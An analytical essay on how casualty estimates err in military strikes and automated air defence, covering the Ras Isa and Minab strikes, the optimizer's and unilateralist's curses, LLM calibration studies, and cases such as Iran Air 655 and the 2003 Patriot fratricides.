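On the evening of 17 April 2025, US aircraft attacked Yemen's Ras Isa oil port to cut off fuel and revenue from the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of the country's north. The official findings reached Congress 16 months later. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) reports that the military judged it more likely than not that the attack had killed 80 civilians. The military based that figure on intelligence, imagery and public reporting, and did not visit the port or interview anyone.

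Airwars (2025) independently reached a very similar count, identifying 84 dead civilians by name from tributes and testimony that relatives and colleagues had posted online. Most worked at the port, and at least three were children. Human Rights Watch (2025) sent the Pentagon preliminary findings within three weeks of the attack and received no response.

The Pentagon has not published how many deaths, if any, the planners predicted. They may have misjudged who was there, expecting the port to be nearly empty at half past nine at night. Or they may have expected dozens of deaths and decided the fuel was important enough to justify them. In that case their estimate would have been sound, though their judgement about proportionality may have been wrong. We cannot tell which happened from the death toll alone. No one has shown that AI played a part.

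Counts for the whole campaign differ more. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilian deaths in Yemen in 2025, all from three strikes, and was still assessing 15 other incidents there. Airwars counted at least 258. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Costs of War Project at Brown University counted 208. Outside counts could be too high because the Houthis tend to stress civilian victims. An analyst quoted by Fortune thought that one strike on what the Houthis had called a tribal gathering had killed perhaps 70 fighters. The Pentagon's total is likely too low, at least until it finishes the other 15 assessments.

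### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, a US strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. Drop Site News interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The highest figure in circulation is in the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, which refers to credible reports of at least 175 deaths.

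President Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which US forces were attacking. Central Command had set the missile's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's targeting software carried warnings to re-verify the old data, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency". A person quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that targeting staff are supposed to check both the target and the civilians around it as close to real time as possible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) says that relying on outdated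 intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

No casualty estimate for the strike is public, but if the planners thought the building was still part of the base, they would have had no reason to expect children in it. Their estimate would then have been far too low no matter how well they predicted the blast.

AI may have contributed to the school strike. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says Pentagon investigators found an "over-reliance on artificial intelligence", along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. That is more than anyone has established about Ras Isa, but the Pentagon has not released the findings. Amnesty International USA notes that Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in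 Iran. Until the report comes out, AI's part in the strike is an unproven allegation, and the old coordinates could have sent a missile to the school without any AI.

### What a force learns if it does not look

In most of these cases, the weapon hit where its operators aimed it. Khan found that US precision bombs nearly always hit their aiming points. Apart from the secondary explosions, the large errors were about the people present, the subject analysts know least about: who lived in the house, who had moved in, and whether the men in the trucks were fighters.

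Only an investigation after the strike can reveal that kind of error. If Khan and Gopal's rate held throughout Iraq, about 200 of every 1,000 strikes would have killed civilians, and the coalition would have recorded about six of those. An officer reading the records would think that strikes almost never killed civilians. Software trained on them would learn the same thing, because its data would list about 194 of the deadly strikes as killing no civilians.

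Planners' initial beliefs about who is in a building also bias their assessment after the strike. If they think it holds only fighters, they will count the bodies as fighters, as the coalition did with the Razzo family. Footage may also miss the residents after the strike, as it did before.

In 2018, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the National Defense University studied civilian deaths in Pentagon operations. One of the researchers told Khan that almost all of his findings from the assessments had been cut from the final report. After several botched strikes, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to standardise its data on civilian harm and create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which would collect lessons and train commands.

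Much of that has since been cut. According to CBS News, the center had nine full-time employees by the end of the 2025 fiscal year, down from a staff of 40. Officials told CBS that the center and the wider programme had lost about 90 per cent of their personnel since March 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Army had stopped funding the data platform, and that by April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had still not decided what to do with the center. The center still exists because Congress established it by law, and it has studied the Yemen campaign. The Atlantic reported in August that the Pentagon was considering restoring up to half of the lost posts.

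Early information about a strike may change little, as in Minab. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. More than four months later, it had published no findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the intelligence review was also delayed. By October, Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff that the report would not be released until after the November midterm elections, though an official said the investigation was still going on. The House and Senate have both drafted provisions to force the report's release.

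### Are the published cases typical?

Defenders of these campaigns can reply that the public hears only about the strikes that went wrong. Reporters went to Hawija and Minab because so many people had died there. Nobody writes about the hundreds of strikes that harmed no one, as expected, or about a strike that killed no one when analysts had expected eight deaths. Hegseth told Congress in May 2026, in testimony quoted by Airwars, that no country takes more measures to minimise civilian casualties.

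The reply is right about the individual cases. Three bad predictions cannot show how often predictions are bad, and neither can 216 credible assessments, since a case was judged credible only if civilians had probably been harmed. The reply is much weaker against the survey in Iraq, because Khan and Gopal went to every strike site in their three areas, including the four in five where no civilian had died.

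Their survey shows how often strikes killed civilians, but it does not measure the error in the estimates, because commanders may have predicted and accepted some of those deaths. The coalition's public count makes it unlikely that they predicted most of them, but ruling that out would require the estimates themselves.

The selection argument is also awkward for the armed forces that use it, because they hold the records that could support it. If a force has recorded civilian deaths in six of 1,000 strikes, it may have noticed every case, or it may have noticed only six of 200. To find out, the force could pick a few hundred past strikes at random, retrieve the estimate for each, and send people to check the sites.

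## Why the option with the fewest predicted deaths understates harm

Casualty estimates can be right on average and still be too low for the attacks that armed forces carry out. Any one estimate may be too high or too low, but software that picks the option with the fewest predicted deaths will tend to pick one whose estimate is too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions. A company that always chooses the project with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if its analysts are unbiased. Likewise, a force that checked a random sample of its past strikes could find more deaths than predicted even if nobody had made a systematic mistake.

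### Ten places to intercept a missile

Suppose a battery can intercept a missile at any of ten points, and its software estimates the expected deaths for each. The true values average 10, with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of them lie between 7 and 13. The software's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 4. The estimates therefore have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5.

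The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. With a mean of 10 deaths and a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate therefore averages 10 − 1.54 × 5 = 2.3 deaths, or 7.7 below the mean. The estimates have a variance of 25, of which 9 comes from real differences between the options and 16 from estimation errors. On average, only 9/25, or 0.36, of the 7.7-death advantage is real, so the chosen option's true death toll averages 10 − 0.36 × 7.7 = 7.2.

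If the battery could fire only when its lowest casualty estimate was below 5, it would usually fire when it should not. The lowest estimate is below 5 about 80% of the time, but the chosen option's true figure is below 5 only about 20% of the time.

The bell curve is a simplification, since it sometimes produces a negative number of deaths. Rounding negative estimates up to zero would raise the average lowest estimate from 2.3 to about 2.7. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows that the effect does not depend on the bell curve. The chosen option's estimate is no higher than the truly best option's, and its true figure is no lower. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true figure, is therefore no greater than the best option's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is on average no higher than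 its true figure.

The gap grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler calculate that when all the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 85 per cent of the estimates' standard deviation with three options and 154 per cent with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook figure of about twice the standard deviation for 30. If the battery had 30 interception points, its lowest estimate would average about zero, while the true figure for that point would average 6.3. Searching more options would save about one life per launch, but the prediction would be even further from the truth.

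Clear differences between the options reduce the understatement, because the software is then more likely to pick the best one, but they reduce it less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007), they reported an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, up from 0.22, even though analysts pick the best option 73 per cent of the time.

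### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what is already known about similar options. For the battery, that means keeping only 0.36 of each estimate's distance from the average:

corrected estimate = 10 + 0.36 × (estimate − 10)

The factor is the variance of the true figures divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors, which is 9/(9 + 16), or 0.36. Applying it changes an estimate of 2.3 to 7.2, which fails the cut-off.

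When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction moves them towards 10 without changing their order, so the software picks the same interception point as before. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, explains that the decision-maker's mistake in such cases is to expect too much from the choice, not to choose badly. But the correction can change a battery's decision about whether to fire at all. If holding fire would lead to 6 expected deaths, firing looks better on the raw estimate of 2.3 but worse on the corrected estimate of 7.2. A planner who added up the raw estimates for the chosen points across 100 such launches would expect about 230 deaths, when the true expectation is about 720.

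The correction can also change the order of the options if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the software predicts 5 deaths with a well-tested interceptor and 3 with a new one, and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the tested interceptor and 6 for the new one. The estimate for the tested interceptor keeps 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 of its distance from the average of 10 and becomes 5.5, while the estimate for the new one keeps 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and becomes 8.6.

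The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this problem for charities. The estimates for half the charities had errors four times as large as those for the other half, but both groups were equally effective on average. The charity with the highest estimate came from the uncertain group 93 per cent of the time. Ignoring that group would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

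The numbers needed for the correction are hard to find. Analysts can see that their estimates have a standard deviation of 5, but not how much of that spread is error. If the true figures had a standard deviation of 4 and the errors 3, the correction factor would be 0.64 and the corrected estimate 5.1. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 2, the corrected estimate would be 3.5, and the launch would pass. Only checks on the ground after earlier attacks can show how large the errors are, and armed forces have made few of them.

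The result also depends on which average is used. If similar interceptions at night cause 4 deaths on average, an estimate of 2.3 becomes 3.4 instead of 7.2. An officer who wanted to fire could pick a group of past cases with a low average, so whoever chooses the comparison group should do so before seeing the estimate.

Ben-Haim also asks where the probabilities for Smith and Winkler's correction would come from. He suggests setting a worst acceptable result and choosing the option that could tolerate the largest error without exceeding that limit. With a limit of 8 deaths, the tested interceptor could tolerate an error of (8 − 5)/1 = 3 standard deviations, and the new one only (8 − 3)/6 ≈ 0.8. This method requires no average, but it still requires the size of the errors. The choice can also depend on the limit, because with a limit below about 5.4 deaths, the new interceptor could tolerate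 the larger error.

### When most attacks kill few people

Software may report the median number of deaths, which half of all outcomes exceed, or the single most likely number, rather than the expected number. Both can be far below the expected number when most attacks kill few people but some kill very many.

Suppose the deaths from a type of strike follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median is 2 deaths, and the standard deviation of the logarithms, called sigma, is 1.5. The mean, or expected number of deaths, is then 2 × e^(1.5²/2) = 6.2, while the most likely outcome is close to zero. An analyst who reported the median would place the strike below a cut-off of 5 deaths, even though the mean is above it.

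About one strike in 16 would kill more than 20 people, and those strikes would account for nearly half of all the deaths. A record of only ten strikes has a roughly even chance of including none of them, and it would then show an average of about 3.4 deaths per strike. Software trained on that record could match every strike in it and still predict little more than half the true average.

### Errors that every copy shares

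Random errors in predicted deaths largely cancel over many engagements, provided that nobody uses the predictions to choose between options. If the software assesses a single option in each of 1,000 engagements, and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4 deaths, the predicted total will typically be off by about 126 deaths (4 × √1,000), or 0.13 per engagement.

A mistake built into every copy of the software adds up across batteries. If all the batteries use the same outdated population map and miss two deaths each time, the predicted total is 2,000 too low. Errors from selection also add up, even without a shared mistake. If each battery picks the lowest of ten estimates, as before, the predicted total is about 4,900 too low.

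Shared errors can reduce the optimizer's curse. If the map leaves out two deaths at every interception point, the software still ranks the points correctly. But the same mistake makes every launch look safer than it is, so the battery may still fire when it should hold.

Checking an AI model's estimate against other copies of the same model gives limited help, because the copies tend to make the same errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared copies of the same model on 50 forecasting questions and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.68. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly, no better than a single copy, which answered 70.2 per cent correctly.

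Buying software from several companies may help, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Individual commanders also have little reason to choose a different system. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user yet produce worse results overall than noisier independent judges.

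### When any one of several defenders can fire

Independent judgements cause a different problem when each defender can act alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want the best result for everyone. Each member acts if she estimates that acting would do more good than harm. If acting would be harmful, one overly optimistic member is enough to cause the harm.

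Suppose firing at an object would be a mistake, and the net harm equals one standard deviation of each crew's error in estimating it. Even if no crew is biased or selfish, a single crew would wrongly fire 16 per cent of the time. If the crews judge independently, the chance that at least one fires is about 50 per cent with four crews and 82 per cent with ten.

In the earlier airliner example, the software mistook one airliner in 100 for a drone. If four batteries with independent errors cover the same city and any of them may fire, the risk to each airliner rises to nearly 4 in 100. The risk would stay close to 1 in 100 if all four ran the same software on the same radar data, because they would mistake the same airliners for drones.

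Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the members should share their information, defer to a common decision, or each require a larger expected benefit before acting. In a model where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each member should act only if her estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. Choosing the right threshold requires everyone to know roughly how many others could act.

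An air force can avoid most of this by assigning each target to one battery, at least while communications work. Rival states that could each bomb a suspected weapons plant have no common commander to assign targets. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the general advice to conform, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support that advice. The objection is fair in science or journalism, where dissenters can do a great deal of good, but there is much less to gain when a battery fires at an airliner against everyone else's judgement.

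### Whether AI models know how sure to be

All of these corrections depend on knowing how wrong an estimate might be. An AI model can output a probability with its answer. It is well calibrated if, for example, events to which it assigns a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have tested calibration in several fields, with mixed results.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don’t Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test that uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi about events whose outcomes became known only after the models were trained. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 such questions, and that most did worse than a forecaster who simply gave the base rate (how often such events happen overall).

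*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results. On 1,367 events, also from Kalshi, leading models forecast about as well as market prices and were better calibrated. But 76 per cent of the events were in sport, where forecasters have long records of similar contests, while a defender facing a new kind of drone has no such record.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four answers and stating 25 per cent each time scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester. Five models did worse than random guessing would have. The worst,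 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newest.

The models could only guess at the answers to one set of questions, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day. The better models stated about 25 per cent confidence, which is right for a guess among four options. This is encouraging, because an analyst often has to guess who is inside a building. But four options make 25 per cent an obvious figure, and a model estimating how many people are asleep in a house has no such figure to fall back on.

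The results vary by task even for confident answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that some models' stated confidence on mathematical proofs was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. GPT-5.2 was off by less than one point when it gave its highest level of confidence.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open geometry problems that it estimated it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 problems that turned out to be suitable, its average estimate was 62 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only nine. Part of this gap may be an example of the optimizer's curse, because the model chose problems for which its estimates were high.

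The model's probabilities were still useful for ranking, since a problem it solved had a higher stated probability than one it failed to solve about 71 per cent of the time. A model like this might help a crew choose between interception points, but the crew could not safely use its figures to decide whether to fire. None of these tests involved casualties, and the differences between tasks suggest that armed forces would have to test a model on casualty estimates before relying on its confidence.

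### Intervals, margins and restraint

One remedy is to report a range instead of a single number. For the lowest of the ten estimates, a simple 90 per cent interval runs from zero to about 9 deaths, so the commander can at least see that the launch may breach the cut-off. But the interval is based on an estimate that is usually too low, so it would contain the true figure only about 70 per cent of the time, and in nearly all the other cases the number of deaths would be above its upper limit. Analysts need to correct the estimate before they calculate the interval.

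Another remedy is to choose an option using one set of data, then re-estimate its harm using another. If the new errors are independent and just as large, the second estimate averages 7.2, the true average. It would fall below the cut-off of 5 only about a third of the time, compared with four-fifths for the first estimate. The crew needs time and a separate source of information to make the second estimate, and another copy of the same model would not be a separate source.

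A crew could instead require a margin and fire only if predicted deaths from firing are well below those from holding fire. The right margin depends on how dangerous the incoming weapon is. The table applies the earlier correction and assumes the crew knows the expected deaths from holding fire.

| Expected deaths if the battery holds fire | Fire only if the lowest estimate is below | Margin |
|---|---|---|
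| 6 | No possible estimate is low enough | – |
| 8 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 15.6 | −3.6 |

A margin saves lives when holding fire is safer than a typical launch, but leads to more deaths when holding fire is more dangerous. If 12 deaths are expected from holding fire, the battery should fire even if its best option has an estimate of 14, because the corrected estimate is 11.4. A fixed margin of 3.6 would forbid that launch. Someone who gives extra weight to deaths the defender causes would still want a margin, but for a moral reason rather than to correct the estimates.

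A simpler option is a default of restraint, under which the machine holds its fire unless the case for firing is clear. People can set this rule in advance, as rule consequentialists would recommend when estimates are poor. It suits a distant threat, such as the suspected drone warehouse.

In air defence, holding fire can also lead to deaths, and requiring several people to approve a launch can lead to more. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the reverse of their original problem, because the most pessimistic member decides for everyone. If four officers must all approve a launch whose benefit would equal the harm of the mistaken launch, at least one will refuse about half the time.

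The optimizer's curse can also make holding fire look too safe. Suppose firing and holding fire would each lead to 6 expected deaths. The software's estimate for firing is exact, but its estimate for holding has an error with a standard deviation of 4. It will choose to hold half the time, and in those cases its estimates for holding will average 2.8 deaths instead of 6.

A biased estimate of the threat is even more dangerous. In the original example, a drone had a 0.6 chance of reaching the apartment block, and firing reduced expected deaths from 6 to 2.2. If software trained during a quiet period estimated that chance at 0.1, it would predict 1 death from holding fire and 1.2 from firing, so it would hold fire. Over 100 such drones, holding fire would lead to an expected 380 more deaths than firing. A wider margin would make this worse, because the battery would hold fire in even more cases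 where firing would save lives.

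## What air defence has done to the people beneath it

Since the 1980s, armed forces have let software shape the decision to fire at aircraft and missiles, so the arguments so far can be tested against real cases. The mistakes are better documented than the successes, because shooting down an airliner leads to an inquiry and stopping a rocket usually does not.

### How a battery decides to fire

The American Patriot system has one of the fullest public records. Its radar tracks an object and its computers classify it, largely by how it flies. According to MIT Technology Review, the computers can distinguish types of missile and predict where each will land, and they show the results as icons on an operator's screen. The system also sends a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If there is no answer, the aircraft may be an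 enemy, or it may be a friendly one with a broken transponder or a missing code.

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how operators control the system. Patriot can fire automatically unless an operator stops it, but in semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

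Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. A mistake there would have mattered little compared with a nuclear war, but Patriot works in airspace full of friendly aircraft. When the US Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The Army began relying on that mode in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage every step. Hawley complains that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence the decision.

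### Rockets that a battery lets fall

Israel's Iron Dome, which entered service in 2011, reportedly does not fire at rockets headed for open ground outside the areas it protects. Its radar tracks the first part of a rocket's flight, and its computer predicts where the rocket will land and compares that point with a map of protected areas.

Patriot crews did something similar in Iraq in 2003. A US Central Command spokesperson, quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, said the crews had destroyed nine Iraqi missiles and left six others alone because of where those six were likely to land.

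This software contains a crude harm calculation. It treats the expected deaths from a rocket outside the protected areas as zero. On that assumption, intercepting the rocket would save nobody and would still scatter debris. People draw the map of protected areas beforehand, much as Zając recommends, and the battery saves its interceptors for rockets that threaten someone.

The rule fails if people live in places marked as empty on the map. In July 2014, a rocket from Gaza killed a Bedouin man, Ouda al-Waj, near Dimona. Many Bedouin in the Negev desert live in villages that Israel does not recognise, and civil rights groups complained that Iron Dome treated these villages as open ground.

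The map also needs a margin around each village, because the predicted landing point is uncertain. Suppose the computer predicts that a rocket will land 200 metres outside a village, with a standard deviation of 150 metres. The rocket then has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the village. If it would kill two people there, letting it fall leads to 0.18 expected deaths. An interceptor that works 8 times in 10 would prevent about 0.15 of them, so firing is better only if the expected deaths from debris are lower than that.

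### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard.

The official inquiry was the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, it found that the crew had misinterpreted data from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew thought it was descending towards them at a fighter's speed. The newspaper's earlier article, *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, reported that the ship's computer records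 showed the airliner climbing.

Aegis tracked the aircraft, but people interpreted the track and a person gave the order. This supports Arkin's argument about scenario fulfilment, since software that relied on the recorded altitude would not have classified the airliner as diving. The software might still have fired, because altitude was only one of the clues.

The equipment was also partly at fault, because it showed the aircraft's altitude as a number without making clear whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the finding of human error but recommended improving the displays. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

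### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how the Tornado's descent matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide what to do. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

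The British board of inquiry identified eight contributory factors. Several of them left the crew with less information than they should have had:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for another form of IFF that coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

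The board also thought the software's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of reflecting the known threat from Iraq. People had set those criteria in advance, so the case shows that limits like Zając's can fail even when the machine follows them.

The board's summary calls the battery "autonomous" because it was operating without a direct link to headquarters, but the crew made the decision to launch. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Under Lazar's necessity test, that would count in favour of waiting, but the crew thought they were the target, and if they had been right, they might have died waiting.

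After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. In Hawley's account, this safeguard failed when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only that they should prepare to fire, but his batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile for the interceptor's seeker to find. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, died.

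Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, so Patriot destroyed about one friendly aircraft per 20,500 flights. The error rate was high because enemy missiles were so rare, as drones were in the earlier airliner example.

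The Army had reason to expect this because its own tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but training did not reflect the problem. Hawley describes a culture of reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

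Investigators disagreed about how much to blame individuals. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command found that those who shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. After the F/A-18 was lost, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight. White's father, a former combat pilot quoted in an article reprinted by the AI Incident Database, did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

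The Air Force then required Patriot units to get permission before every launch, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission first. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles at them.

The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control, but having a human operator is not enough. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that people are bad at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. That weakens the safeguard the Pentagon relies on when it exempts supervised defences from review under Directive 3000.09.

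### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down an airliner that had just taken off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard.

In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board found that the unit's crew had moved their equipment and failed to realign it with north, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired without the permission his orders required, and then fired a second missile.

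By this account, the person who chose to fire was misled by equipment that people had set up incorrectly. Software that could not launch without permission would not have shot down the airliner. But an automatic battery that had the same misalignment and did not need permission might have made the same mistake faster.

Iran was investigating its own armed forces, so its account needs outside support. A Canadian government team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but that Iran had not supplied evidence for its explanation of the misidentification. The team blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open while they expected an American counterattack. Closing it would have protected the passengers even if the operator had made the same mistake.

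### The explosion in Bahrain

Before dawn on 9 March 2026, an explosion hit Mahazza, a residential neighbourhood on Bahrain's Sitra island. Airwars (2026) lists 32 people injured, the youngest two months old. Four of them were critically injured.

US Central Command said that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood and denied that a Patriot had failed. Twelve days later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot was involved. A government spokesperson said that the Patriot had intercepted a drone in the air and saved lives (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*).

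Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood when the explosion happened. They thought that the interceptor had caused most of the damage. Their evidence came from videos, photographs and satellite images:

- One video shows an interceptor flying low and disappearing behind a building at about 240 metres above sea level. A flash follows 1.3 seconds later.
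- Its path leads back to a battery near Riffa, about 7 kilometres away. That battery has been there since at least 2009, but Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024.
- The blast damaged several streets and left no visible crater, which suggests an explosion in the air. Fragments also hit a house about 120 metres further along the interceptor's path.

Three outside experts found no reason to dispute the analysis, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Dawn, *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026). The evidence is fairly strong on who operated the battery but weaker on whether there was a drone. Lewis and colleagues give weight to the absence of drone debris, but neither they nor Reuters could obtain pictures of fragments from a missile or a drone. Bahrain had arrested people for posting videos of attacks, so the lack of pictures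 is weak evidence that there was no drone.

Lewis and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the battery fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. The interceptor may instead have hit a drone at low altitude, or the battery may have fired at a false radar return. They consider it unlikely that the interceptor missed and a drone alone caused the damage. Bahrain denies any malfunction, and Airwars still listed responsibility as contested in July.

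No public evidence shows whether a person authorised the launch or the battery fired in automatic mode. Bahrain has declined even to say whose forces fired. The explosion is therefore evidence that air defence can harm bystanders, but not that a machine made a bad decision.

Even if Bahrain's account is right, the interception may not have been proportionate. Lewis and colleagues think the interceptor was probably a version with an 84-kilogram warhead, heavier than the 50-kilogram warhead on the Iranian drone they use for comparison. They argue that intercepting a drone so low over homes endangered residents as much as the drone did. The launch is even harder to justify if the drone was heading for the island's oil refinery, which was attacked that night, because the residents would then have been in the same position as the southern district in the earlier example.

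### The F-15s over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". That phrase could easily mean a missile battery, so the incident may look like another failure of automatic air defence.

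However, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single fighter may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

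No published inquiry has confirmed this. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) attributes the losses only to friendly fire. But if the reports are right, a pilot made the mistake, and the case counts as a human error in Arkin's comparison between soldiers and machines.

### Machine, operator or both

Failing to fire can also kill people. In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that a timing error in the battery's software had grown over more than 100 hours of continuous operation, until the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place.

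| Case | Deaths | Who or what decided to fire | Main source of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 290 | The captain | Operators, who misread correct data |
| Dhahran, 1991 | 28 | The battery did not fire | Machine |
| Tornado, 2003 | 2 | The crew, relying on the software's classification | Interaction |
| F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | The software, after an ambiguous order | Interaction |
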